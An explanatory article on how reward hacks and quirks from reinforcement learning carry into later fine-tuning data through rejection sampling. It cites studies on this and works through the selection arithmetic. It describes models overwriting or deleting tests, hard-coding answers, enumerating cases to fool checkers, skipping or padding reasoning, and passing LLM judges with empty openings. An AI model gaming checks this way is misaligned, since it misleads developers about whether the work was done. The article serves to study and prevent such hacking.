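# How reward-hacked outputs pass from reinforcement learning into later fine-tuning data

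## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alternate

Companies often train a new language model on text that an older model wrote, after an automatic check removes the answers that failed. Suppose an older coding model receives a number puzzle in one file and a test of the solution in another. It does not find the solution and instead rewrites the test to return "True" whatever the solution file contains. The check uses only the test result, so the transcript enters the training set as a success, and the next model learns to reproduce it, including the edit to the test.

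Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran into this case in *Countdown-Code*. They used a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to write worked solutions for training a group of small open models. When o4-mini could not find a correct solution, it occasionally altered the test or hard-coded the result. The usual filter keeps every transcript that passes, so it kept these too. How such transcripts affect later models depends on how the training methods work and the order in which developers apply them.

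### Two training methods and the step that joins them

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. They then train it in a series of shorter stages, called post-training, mostly using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

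Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt and an example answer and raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}). Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns only the response. The loss has no term for the quality of the answer, so SFT makes a transcript that overwrites a test more likely in the same way as one that solves the problem.

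In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a prompt several times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do the scoring by comparing the final number with a known answer or running a set of tests. A common version of RL weights each attempt by its score minus the average score of its group. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is one reason developers rarely begin RL on a raw model. They first give it a cold start, a small supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set that teaches the answer format and enough basic skill for some attempts to succeed.

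Most current models also write out their reasoning before the final answer, in a chain of thought that can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Automatic checks usually test only the final answer or code, so RL reinforces whatever reasoning preceded a pass, good or bad.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They can resume training from a checkpoint or use it to generate text. In rejection sampling, they draw many answers from a checkpoint, discard those that fail a check, and fine-tune a model on the rest. This step connects the two methods because SFT trains a model to imitate answers from a checkpoint that RL has shaped. If an exploit passes the check more often than honest attempts do, it makes up a larger share of the fine-tuning data than of the answers originally drawn.

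### Why developers feed RL outputs back

The plainest reason to fine-tune on the outputs of RL-trained models is that few people will write out thousands of tokens of reasoning for a hard mathematics problem, while these models do it for the price of the computation. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples gave state-of-the-art results, whereas large machine-written sets now work best on most tasks. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how the developers of that open model collected millions of examples from models they had already trained with RL. They found that dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest responses improved results in mathematics and science by 2 to 4 percent. Sampling four responses to each of the remaining hard prompts, which would be very expensive to get from human experts, added another 1 to 2 percent.

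Some evidence suggests that recycled text is also better to learn from. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a study of open-ended writing tasks, fine-tuned a model on answers that the same model had produced after RL. With 10,000 examples each, this beat ordinary SFT by 2.5 points on average, but it fell short of ordinary SFT on 100,000 examples. The paper attributes part of the gain to the recycled answers being similar to what the base model already writes. That similarity would presumably also help the model pick up the bad habits in the text.

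A second reason to fine-tune between RL runs is to give the next run a better starting model. The *GLM-4.5* team found RL slow on agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. They ran RL from the cold-start model until training reached a set number of steps or the model stopped improving. They then replaced the original cold-start examples with the RL-trained model's responses, trained a better starting model on those, and resumed RL with harder tasks. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more mechanical version for a vision-language model. After each round of RL, the model answers the questions in its own cold-start set, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) grades the results. Any new answer that outscores the reference answer replaces it. A new starting model then trains on the revised set, and the next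 round begins. If an answer fooled the reward model into scoring it above a correct reference, it would replace that reference, and none of the published steps would restore it.

The quality of the data used for fine-tuning before RL has a large effect on how RL goes. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) warns that badly built cold-start data can destabilise RL or make it collapse. The GLM developers also put samples from RL checkpoints back into the cold-start set. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection describes rewriting the reasoning in part of its SFT data to make it shorter and less formulaic. The fine-tuned model scored the same as before on an internal comparison of chat quality, but its scores then rose much faster under an identical RL recipe. Testing a model straight after fine-tuning can therefore miss differences in the SFT data that affect later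 RL.

Developers also reuse model outputs to combine skills. Many teams now train several experts with RL, each on a different skill such as reasoning or conversation, and then train a single student model on the experts' outputs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes doing this with experts in seven areas, including mathematics, code and tool use. It calls the method a more stable and efficient alternative to merging the skills directly through RL, and says it leaves less work for later RL. The developers also used rejection sampling to remove answers that mixed languages or contained needlessly long reasoning, so they evidently expected the experts to produce such answers.

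Finally, anyone who has a set of good answers can train a smaller or cheaper model on them, without access to the weights of the model that wrote the answers and without doing any RL. The small models in the Countdown-Code experiments learned from o4-mini this way.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose recipe several later teams followed, was trained with two rounds of SFT, each followed by RL. This pattern has since become common enough that the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) mentions it in passing. The report describes adding successful transcripts from preliminary RL runs to the SFT data and calls this a feedback loop.

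### Exploits, quirks and ordinary mistakes

A large share of a model's errors never reach the next model. When an attempt contains an ordinary mistake, such as a program that crashes or a wrong sum, it fails the correctness check and rejection sampling discards it.

An exploit, or reward hack, passes the check without doing the task. Khalifa and colleagues could define this exactly because their puzzles let them compute two scores for every attempt. The proxy reward, used in training, is 1 if the test file returns "True" without an error. The true reward is 1 if the model's arithmetic expression equals the target and uses each given number exactly once, judged against the original puzzle, which the model cannot alter. They count an attempt as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

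The definition leaves out intent, which isn't needed in this setting. The original test is exact, so a model that has not solved the puzzle can pass only by tampering with one of the files. Real software tests are less strict. A faulty program written as a real attempt at the problem may pass because nobody wrote a test for the case it gets wrong, and it gets the same pair of scores as a program that rewrote the tests. Both are bad examples to copy, but the faulty program contains one bug, while the rewritten test demonstrates a method that works on any problem whose tests the model can edit.

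A quirk is an unwanted habit that training has reinforced, and it need not involve cheating. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins after one reward signal favoured such language. An answer that mentions a goblin can be entirely correct, so a correctness check passes it. Other quirks include switching languages in mid-answer and repeating phrases. *GLM-4.5* calls these pathologies and notes that they often appear in fewer than 1 percent of outputs. At that rate, a penalty during normal RL seldom has anything to act on, so the GLM-4.5 team had to collect prompts that were especially likely to provoke them.

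A follow-up question can be useful in one training task and a way to collect undeserved reward in another. Reflection's researchers trained one of their experts on exercises in which a simulated user sometimes left out necessary information, so asking a follow-up question was sometimes the right response. The model then began asking for unnecessary clarification in ordinary conversation. The researchers treated this as one of the common ways of gaming the reward for helpfulness and added two graders. One penalised padding, such as unnecessary follow-up questions, and the other penalised holding back, such as asking for clarification instead of answering.

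### Inheritance through weights and through data

These kinds of habits can reach a later model in two ways. Developers can continue training from the earlier model's checkpoint, so the later model starts with all of the earlier one's tendencies, including those that never appeared in a transcript anyone read. Or they can return to a checkpoint from before RL and fine-tune it on the earlier model's outputs. That checkpoint has none of the changes RL made to the weights, so the later model has to learn the earlier one's behaviour from text.

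Filtering a dataset affects only the reward hacking that passes through the data. If the habit is already in the weights, developers need to suppress it with further training or go back to an older checkpoint. Starting fresh avoids inheriting the habit that way, but developers then depend entirely on selecting the text well, since SFT will reinforce any reward-hacked outputs left in it.

GLM-4.5 and Step 3.5 Flash both took the data route for their final models. Each team took a model that had not been through RL and fine-tuned it on the outputs of experts that had. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, used both routes. Three of the sizes, including the largest at 375 billion parameters, went through SFT after RL, so any habit from that RL was still in the weights when fine-tuning began. The fine-tuning text came mainly from two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and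 Kimi K3, and during one phase the team used all of the transcripts without filtering for correctness. The largest model could therefore take on habits from both its own RL and the two outside models.

An earlier model can also shape the data without writing any of it. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) had an RL-trained expert attempt every example in an instruction set several times and used the share of correct attempts to estimate the example's difficulty and reliability. It deleted the examples the expert never solved, on the assumption that they were probably noise or labelling errors. Some surely were, but the rule also removes valid examples that were too hard for the expert, and it would keep examples on which the expert cheated successfully, because they would look solvable.

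Reflection's model Beam went through many of these steps before a single release. The team filtered transcripts from an earlier version of the model for correctness and quality, then fine-tuned an expert on them. During the large RL run that followed, the model kept finding new hacks, so the researchers had to keep revising their rules against reward hacking. To make the final student, they fine-tuned a checkpoint from before post-training on the SFT data of both their experts and on new transcripts the experts had written after RL. The earlier version's habits could therefore reach the final model directly, through its transcripts, and indirectly, through what the experts had learned.

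SFT on this mixture did not recover the experts' full performance, so the team closed the gap with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Lambert describes as a newly popular technique for merging experts. The student writes an answer, and at every token the training pulls its probabilities for the next token towards those of an expert. Reflection's researchers used no other reward at this stage. The procedure falls between the two routes. Although the student never receives the expert's weights, it learns from the expert's full next-token probabilities instead of from finished answers that someone has checked. If an expert tends to edit a test in some situation and the student's own output reaches that situation, the student will learn the same tendency, and a pass-or-fail check on the expert's transcripts would not prevent it.

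## How exploits pass rejection sampling

Developers can remove bad examples from an earlier model's outputs before training a later model on them. Rejection sampling is good at removing ordinary mistakes but bad at removing exploits, especially when developers select the data with the same check that supplied the reward in RL.

### Why the same check lets the exploit through

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes rejection sampling for mathematics problems as keeping only the solutions with correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team sampled several responses per prompt from a checkpoint from its first round of RL and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. For some of the added data, another language model decided what was correct. For the rest, the natural test was the one already used in RL, which checks whether the answer matches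 a reference or the program passes its tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) surveys similar reuse of reward models, which both filter synthetic training data and supply the reward in RL.

RL reinforces cheating that passes the check and discourages cheating that fails it, so after enough steps, most of the cheating left in the model's output passes. If developers then filter new samples with the same check, it removes few of the exploits but removes every honest attempt that came out wrong, so the exploits' share of the data goes up.

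The size of the increase follows from the pass rates. For a given prompt, let h be the share of samples that are exploits, and call all the other samples honest attempts, whether or not they succeed. Let p_E be the pass rate of exploits and p_H the pass rate of honest attempts. Selection keeps h × p_E exploits for every (1 − h) × p_H honest answers, so:

odds of exploit to honest answer after selection = h / (1 − h) × p_E / p_H

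The first fraction is the odds of an exploit before selection, and the second is the selection factor. A factor of 1 leaves the mixture unchanged, a lower factor reduces the exploit's share, and a higher factor increases it. When an exploit always passes, the factor is 1 / p_H, which is never less than 1 and grows as the problem gets harder to solve honestly.

### One round on an easy and a hard prompt

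Suppose that 1 percent of a checkpoint's samples on an easy prompt are hacks, which always pass, and 80 percent of the rest are correct. On a hard prompt, 5 percent are hacks and only 1 percent of the rest are correct. These rates are invented for illustration.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks among all samples | 1% | 5% |
| Pass rate of honest attempts | 80% | 1% |
| Samples that pass the check | 80.2% | 5.95% |
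| Selection factor | 1.25 | 100 |
| Hacks among kept samples | about 1.2% | about 84% |

Selection hardly changes the mix of honest attempts and hacks on the easy prompt. On the hard prompt, the check rejects nearly all the honest attempts and none of the hacks, so most of the remaining outputs are hacks.

The share of hacks in the finished dataset also depends on how developers combine the prompts. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts and every passing sample kept, hacks make up about 7 percent of the data, up from 3 percent before selection. The share stays this low only because easy prompts supply 93 percent of the kept samples. Developers who want the next model to improve on hard problems will not want that balance, and an obvious remedy is to keep the same number of answers for each prompt.

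Suppose developers draw 16 samples per prompt and keep one passing sample at random, if there is one. Almost every easy prompt yields an example, and so do about 63 percent of the hard ones. Hard prompts now make up 38 percent of the dataset, and the share of hacks rises to about 33 percent. Drawing 64 samples per prompt raises that share to about 42 percent, because the extra draws find a passing answer for almost every hard prompt and most of those answers are hacks.

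A check that catches most hacks can still leave many in the data for hard prompts. If it caught four out of five, the hack share on the easy prompt would fall to about 0.25 percent, but on the hard prompt it would still be about 51 percent, because hacks would pass twenty times as often as honest attempts. To clean the data for a prompt, a check has to pass exploits less often than honest attempts at that prompt. On the hardest problems, honest attempts rarely pass, so the check can miss very few exploits.

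The example assumes that models cheat more on hard problems, and good evidence supports this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often solutions reach an answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The rate was 2.2 percent on easy textbook problems, 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since a physics benchmark that is one of the hardest had the lowest rate among the harder sets, 16 percent. They suggest this is because its answers are symbolic formulas, which are harder to search for than whole numbers or names.

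Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Models had to find a rule for why some trains go east and others west, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car." Some models instead listed the eastbound trains one by one, which the checker accepted because it tested only whether each train got the right label. Across all the models, these shortcuts occurred 40 times in the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones.

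### Matching a final answer

Comparing the final answer with a reference is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't check the rest of the transcript, so transcripts with correct answers enter the SFT data even when their reasoning played no part in reaching those answers.

The simplest way to pass is to guess. About 22,000 of the RL questions that *DeepSeek-R1* describes are science questions with four to eight options, and the reward depends only on the option chosen. A blind guess passes between 12.5 and 25 percent of the time. If a model worked out the answer in 10 percent of its samples and guessed among four options in the rest, about 69 percent of the kept transcripts would contain reasoning that ended in a lucky guess. The damage would be limited in DeepSeek's case, because science questions supplied only about 10,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples in the fine-tuning set.

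*Self-Explore* (2024) argues that the problem mostly goes away when the space of possible answers is large, such as when the answer can be any number, because a correct answer then strongly suggests sound reasoning. This holds for blind guessing, but less so for a model that can search for an answer and test candidates as it goes, which Ren and colleagues found in many solutions. In one of their examples, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It narrowed the search by taking the sixth root, about 200,162, then tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one matched.

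It is debatable whether this example is a bad one to learn from. Ren and colleagues count it as a hack because a local numerical search replaced the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. Other examples are more clearly bad. In physics, 66 percent of the shortcuts they found involved guessing a formula and then fitting or checking it. In chemistry, 60 percent involved proposing a plausible answer and checking only that it fit the question. A model that learns from such transcripts learns to assert the crucial step without deriving it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that this can limit self-improvement, since a model trained on its own solutions may seem to be learning to reason when it is only reaching correct answers through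 flawed steps.

Ren and colleagues also report how often shortcuts appear among all of a model's solutions and among only the correct ones, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of selecting by final answer. The shares are 20.9 and 21.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and 17.7 and 17.8 percent for Qwen3.7-Max. Both pairs imply a selection factor of almost exactly 1, so keeping only correct answers would not have lowered the share of shortcuts. For GPT-4.1, a much weaker model, the share falls from 60.4 to 44.1 percent, a factor of about 0.5, and only 7 percent of its shortcuts led to a correct answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, which is not a weak model, also has a factor of about 0.5, so capability alone doesn't determine the factor.

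These factors probably understate the enrichment on individual prompts, because each one pools problems of different difficulty. Shortcuts occur mostly on hard problems, where most attempts of any kind fail, and this lowers their overall pass rate relative to that of honest attempts. On a single hard problem, the shortcut may still pass more often than an honest derivation.

These measurements are rough. The panel of language models that did the labelling found only 61 percent of the shortcuts that human experts had identified in a test set, which is why Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. But the panel also flagged 17 percent of the solutions that the experts considered clean, so the lowest rates could be too high.

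Their last experiment supports the idea that shortcuts replace honest failures. When they told models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up, reported accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. The models mostly gave up on problems they had been solving by shortcut.

### Running tests

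Sloppy reasoning in the transcript matters less for code than in answer matching, because the program has to run and produce the right outputs. Exploits target the tests instead. Helff and colleagues list several from earlier research on coding models: overwriting the unit tests, replacing the scoring function while the program runs, deleting assertions that would fail, and ending the program early so that it reports success. A model can also hard-code the expected outputs if they are available to it.

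These exploits need different kinds of access, so developers can block some of them by changing how they set up the tests. Hard-coding works only if the model can see or deduce the test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* describes competition problems with hidden tests, which a program that memorised the visible examples should fail, giving a selection factor close to 0. Overwriting works only if the model can write to the files that decide the score. The Countdown-Code puzzles allow this by design. Many realistic coding tasks also allow it unintentionally, because an agent that repairs software often needs permission to edit the whole project.

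Hidden tests still miss some exploits. For one set of competition problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate test inputs. It dropped any test that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that exposed known incorrect ones. This is a sensible way to catch human contestants' mistakes, but a trick that no contestant had tried would not be among the incorrect solutions, so the tests would catch it only by luck.

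In the train puzzles, whether an exploit passes depends on the checker. A model can hard-code its answer by listing the eastbound trains, so Helff and colleagues built a second checker to catch this. It renames every train and car, then applies the model's rule again. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names no longer matches any trains.

They then trained two copies of the same model with the same RL procedure, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. With the original checker, a gap between the two scores opened partway through training and kept growing, which means the model was learning to list trains. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. If used to select data, the renaming checker would have a selection factor of 0 for these shortcuts, since they define a shortcut as an answer that passes the original checker and fails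 the renaming one. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, and most tasks have no equally simple way to disguise the test without changing the problem.

People reading the transcripts can miss these exploits. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote its list as a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has this car, or that one, and so on through the cars. Someone skimming the dataset could easily take that for a real solution. GPT-5-mini also produced more shortcuts at higher reasoning settings, with none at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

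### Format rules

Developers usually want a model's reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another, and they often reward this with simple pattern matching. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a small model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Under their early format rules they kept seeing the model cheat, and they list seven ways it did so:

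- giving an answer without any reasoning
- putting the reasoning inside the answer section
- guessing repeatedly
- adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- arranging a correct answer so that the program could not extract it properly
- going back to reasoning after it had already answered
- filling the reasoning section with the question, or with a stock phrase such as "thinking process here"

Rejection sampling would discard a correct answer that the program can't extract, because the check counts it as a failure. But it would keep a transcript in which the model skips the reasoning, or fills that section with a stock phrase, and still gets the answer right. This happens quite often by chance on small puzzles. With three characters, each either a knight or a knave, there are eight possible answers, so a random guess is right one time in eight. Training on that transcript then teaches the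 next model to skip the reasoning, in the same format that developers use to teach it to reason.

Xie and colleagues tightened the rules to require that each section marker appear exactly once and in the right order, that the reasoning be genuine, and that the answer be easy to extract. A response with the wrong format lost a point, and one with a missing or unreadable answer lost two more. They describe the resulting rules as nearly unhackable, which is plausible for the placement of the markers. But it is much harder to check with a pattern whether the text between the markers is real reasoning, and a model could use padding to satisfy a simple rule such as a minimum length.

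### A language model as judge

Many answers are too varied for exact matching, so developers use a language model to judge whether a response agrees with the reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an RL run that collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

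A range of judges then graded ten such empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark or a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
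| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these judges are now old, and newer ones may well reject these particular phrases. The more lasting lesson for developers choosing a judge is that testing it on ordinary responses can miss its weaknesses. On such responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. That test would have given no warning, because a model trained against the judge with RL no longer produces ordinary responses.

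When judging answers to competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the one-word answer "Solution" 90.9 percent of the time. If honest attempts passed 10 percent of the time, "Solution" would be kept about 9 times as often as an honest attempt. If it made up 1 percent of the samples, it would then make up about 8 percent of the kept ones.

Using a different judge for selection than for RL should help, since the model has had no training against the second one. But judges from other companies also accepted the empty responses that Zhao and colleagues found with one judge, to varying degrees, and Llama 3 70B accepted them even more often. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Removing the question from the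 prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the reference, worked much better on mathematics, lowering Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6 percent to zero. On general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs to see the question, the rate only fell from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. For a known type of exploit, the most effective fix was to train the judge on 20,000 empty openings labelled as wrong, which brought the rate close to zero even for phrases outside the training set.

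*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because large-scale RL tends to find ways to exploit them. The team had no good alternative for general helpfulness, so it used a reward model there, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second round of RL. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. Yet when the team widened its fine-tuning data to questions that simple rules could not grade, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge some of the answers. The judging prompt included the question and asked for an analysis before the verdict. The first-round checkpoint had not trained against that judge, so it was less likely to have a well-practised exploit, but the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that exploits were still possible.

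### Why quirks pass too

As with the goblin metaphors, a correctness check passes a correct answer even if it contains a quirk. If answers with the quirk pass as often as answers without it, the selection factor is 1, and the quirk appears in the same share of the data after selection as before. A better correctness check would not change this, because the answers are correct.

In practice, few habits are exactly neutral. Xie and colleagues compared the scores of responses with and without particular words. Responses with "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored noticeably higher, while those with "recheck" scored lower, probably because the model used that word when it was unsure of its answer. A habit that tends to accompany correct answers becomes more common in the kept data, whether or not it helps produce them.

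Selection by score can make the same trait rarer in one task and more common in another. In the knights-and-knaves experiments, responses that contained words from other languages generally scored lower, so selection by score would have made language mixing rarer. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores dropped slightly. This suggests that mixing was roughly neutral in mathematics and may have been a small advantage in code.

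Rejection sampling multiplies a quirk's odds by the selection factor, so even a small advantage in pass rate increases the quirk's share of the accepted answers. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers contain a quirk, and these pass 84 percent of the time while the others pass 80 percent of the time. The selection factor is 84/80, or 1.05, and the quirk's share rises to about 10.4 percent. This change is small, but it can build up if developers repeat the cycle.

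The effect is larger when developers keep the highest-scoring answer instead of any passing one. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the quirk raises the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice by comparing a few answers. If developers keep the best of 16, an answer with the quirk is about 1.2 times as likely to be kept as one without it, and the share of answers with the quirk rises from 10 percent to nearly 12 percent in a single round. Drawing more answers per prompt increases the advantage, because small differences in the average matter most among the highest scores.

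## Language mixing and formatting in DeepSeek-R1's training stages

DeepSeek trained its R1 model in several stages. Models in this family sometimes switch between Chinese and English in the middle of a chain of thought. The team filtered mixed-language text out of both fine-tuning sets and rewarded the model for keeping to one language in both rounds of RL, but the finished model still mixes languages. The appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* describes these steps in enough detail to work out how the habit could have passed from one stage to the next, although it gives few numbers for how often the habit occurred.

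### The five models

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with RL alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. The team then used R1-Zero's answers as raw material for R1's cold start. R1 went through three intermediate checkpoints, named Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The last column of the table gives the share of problems each model solved on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

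| Model | Starting weights | Training | Step against language mixing | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL only | none | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on cold-start data | filter and translation | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | first round of RL | language reward | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples | filter | 78.1% |
| R1 | Dev3 | second round of RL | language reward | 79.8% |

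According to the appendix, both SFT stages fine-tuned V3-Base for two to three passes over the data. The team therefore dropped RL-trained weights twice, after R1-Zero and after Dev2, and Dev3 could learn Dev2's habits only from text. The main text says only that the team applied rejection sampling and SFT "once more" after the first round of RL, which sounds as if fine-tuning continued from Dev2.

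Most of the reasoning skill that RL had produced evidently carried over to new weights through the fine-tuning data. V3-Base solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems when R1-Zero's training began. Dev3 solved 78.1 percent without any RL of its own, slightly more than Dev2, which had written most of its reasoning examples. Dev3 also had a higher rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces, 1746 against Dev2's 1687. Some of Dev3's gain may come from the other data in its fine-tuning set.

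Stylistic habits can also carry over between training stages. R1-Zero tended to write "we" in its reasoning or to avoid the first person. DeepSeek wanted reasoning that users would find more natural, so it deliberately wrote the cold-start data with "I", and the finished R1 uses "I" more often. If the cold-start data caused this change, its effect lasted through both rounds of RL and a fresh start from V3-Base. The cold-start data may not be the only cause, because the team also prepared other fine-tuning data in a conversational tone.

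### How R1-Zero's answers became cold-start data

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Neither depended on the reasoning's readability or language. By the end of training, R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its outputs were hard to read. It sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and its closing summary contained only the final answer. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing came from V3-Base's pretraining data, which was mostly Chinese and English.

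To make the cold-start set, the team collected a few thousand reasoning questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times at a temperature of 1.0, a fairly random sampling setting. It kept the correct, readable answers, using a symbolic algebra program to compare mathematical expressions with the reference and simple rules to remove text that repeated itself or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, then rewrote the reasoning and summaries of the remaining answers. Its instructions included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

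Annotators first rewrote some reasoning traces in a more conversational style, and a language model rewrote the rest using these as examples. Annotators then checked all of the model's output.

Text that has already passed a filter for mixed languages might still need translation because the filter missed some cases. A chain of thought can also be entirely in English when the question is in Chinese, and a rule that looks for two languages in one text would not detect this.

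Rewriting is stronger than filtering because it can repair an example instead of deleting it, but it mostly repairs language and formatting. DeepSeek's prompt for writing summaries instructed the model to stay faithful to the given reasoning and add no new steps. If R1-Zero had reached a correct answer by a lucky guess, the rewriting step would have produced a tidy account of the guess, in one language and clearly formatted. Only the human check could have caught the guess, and DeepSeek describes that check as one for quality and consistency.

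The clean-up made Dev1 much better than R1-Zero at following formatting instructions, scoring 71.7 against 46.6 percent on a test of this skill, but Dev1 was 19 points behind on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. The first round of RL then recovered most of the difference.

### The language-consistency reward

In the first round of RL, the team added a third term to the reward:

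language reward = words in the target language / all words, counted in the chain of thought

If a Chinese question gets a 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 English words in it, the language consistency reward is 0.95. The team added it directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning and other tasks.

This discourages mixing more or less strongly depending on the other answers to the same question. DeepSeek's RL algorithm draws a group of 16 answers to each question and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers are correct and well formatted and only one has the 50 English words, their rewards differ only in the language term. The mixed answer gets a weight of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, so training pushes hard against mixing.

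Now suppose only eight of the 16 answers are correct, and one of those eight is the mixed one. The correct answers in a single language get +1.01, the wrong ones get −1.00, and the mixed answer gets +0.91. Training makes the mixed answer more likely, by almost as much as if it had contained no English. So the penalty for a few foreign words has little effect on questions the model only sometimes answers correctly, which teach it the most about reasoning. If mixing made a correct answer even slightly more likely, training would favor it on those questions.

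Other developers have discouraged language mixing with different rules. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an RL stage with a learned reward model in which any non-English token in the response to a purely English prompt counted as mixing. Such a response was scored 10 points below the lowest score in the batch, so a single stray word was penalized as heavily as a whole paragraph. *Magistral* (2025) describes a milder rule, a bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found all three parts of a transcript to be in the same language. The Magistral team reports that this bonus and the translation of some English problems into other languages were enough to make the model follow the user's language with little mixing and no loss on reasoning tasks.

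A language reward is itself a proxy that models can hack. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method that combines two rewards. One uses an off-the-shelf detector to check whether the whole response is in the target language. The other uses a stronger model to judge how closely the reasoning matches reasoning in a language the trained model handles better. The trained model often wrote poor text that mixed in many English and Chinese words but contained enough of the target language to satisfy the detector. The same kind of yes-or-no language reward largely worked in another method that lacked the second reward, so the problem seems to have come from combining the two. DeepSeek's language reward counts words, which makes it harder to satisfy with a small amount of the target language, but fluent filler would still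 earn full marks.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The team trained it on the same cold-start data as R1, then ran RL with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more as training went on without the reward, while with it, language consistency stayed stable but the model was slightly worse at coding. This is one pair of runs on one small model, but the cold-start data had already been filtered and translated, and people had checked it, so the growing mixing in the run without the reward is hard to attribute to examples the model had copied.

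### The second fine-tuning set

Dev2 then generated the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples in the large fine-tuning set. The team describes Dev2's output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so they removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. Dev2 still mixed languages after a round of RL with the language reward, so the reward had at most reduced the mixing.

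The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software work. Some came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. For some tasks, V3 wrote a chain of thought to go with the answer, following style rules that called for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. Human annotators checked the results.

Dev2's reasoning makes up about three-quarters of the examples in the set, but a larger share of the tokens, because the average mathematics example has 6,094 tokens and the average code example 7,436, compared with 1,420 for general tasks. Multiplying out the published figures gives about 4.3 billion tokens in total, roughly nine-tenths of them reasoning. SFT trains on every token of every answer, so Dev2's way of writing dominated what Dev3 learned.

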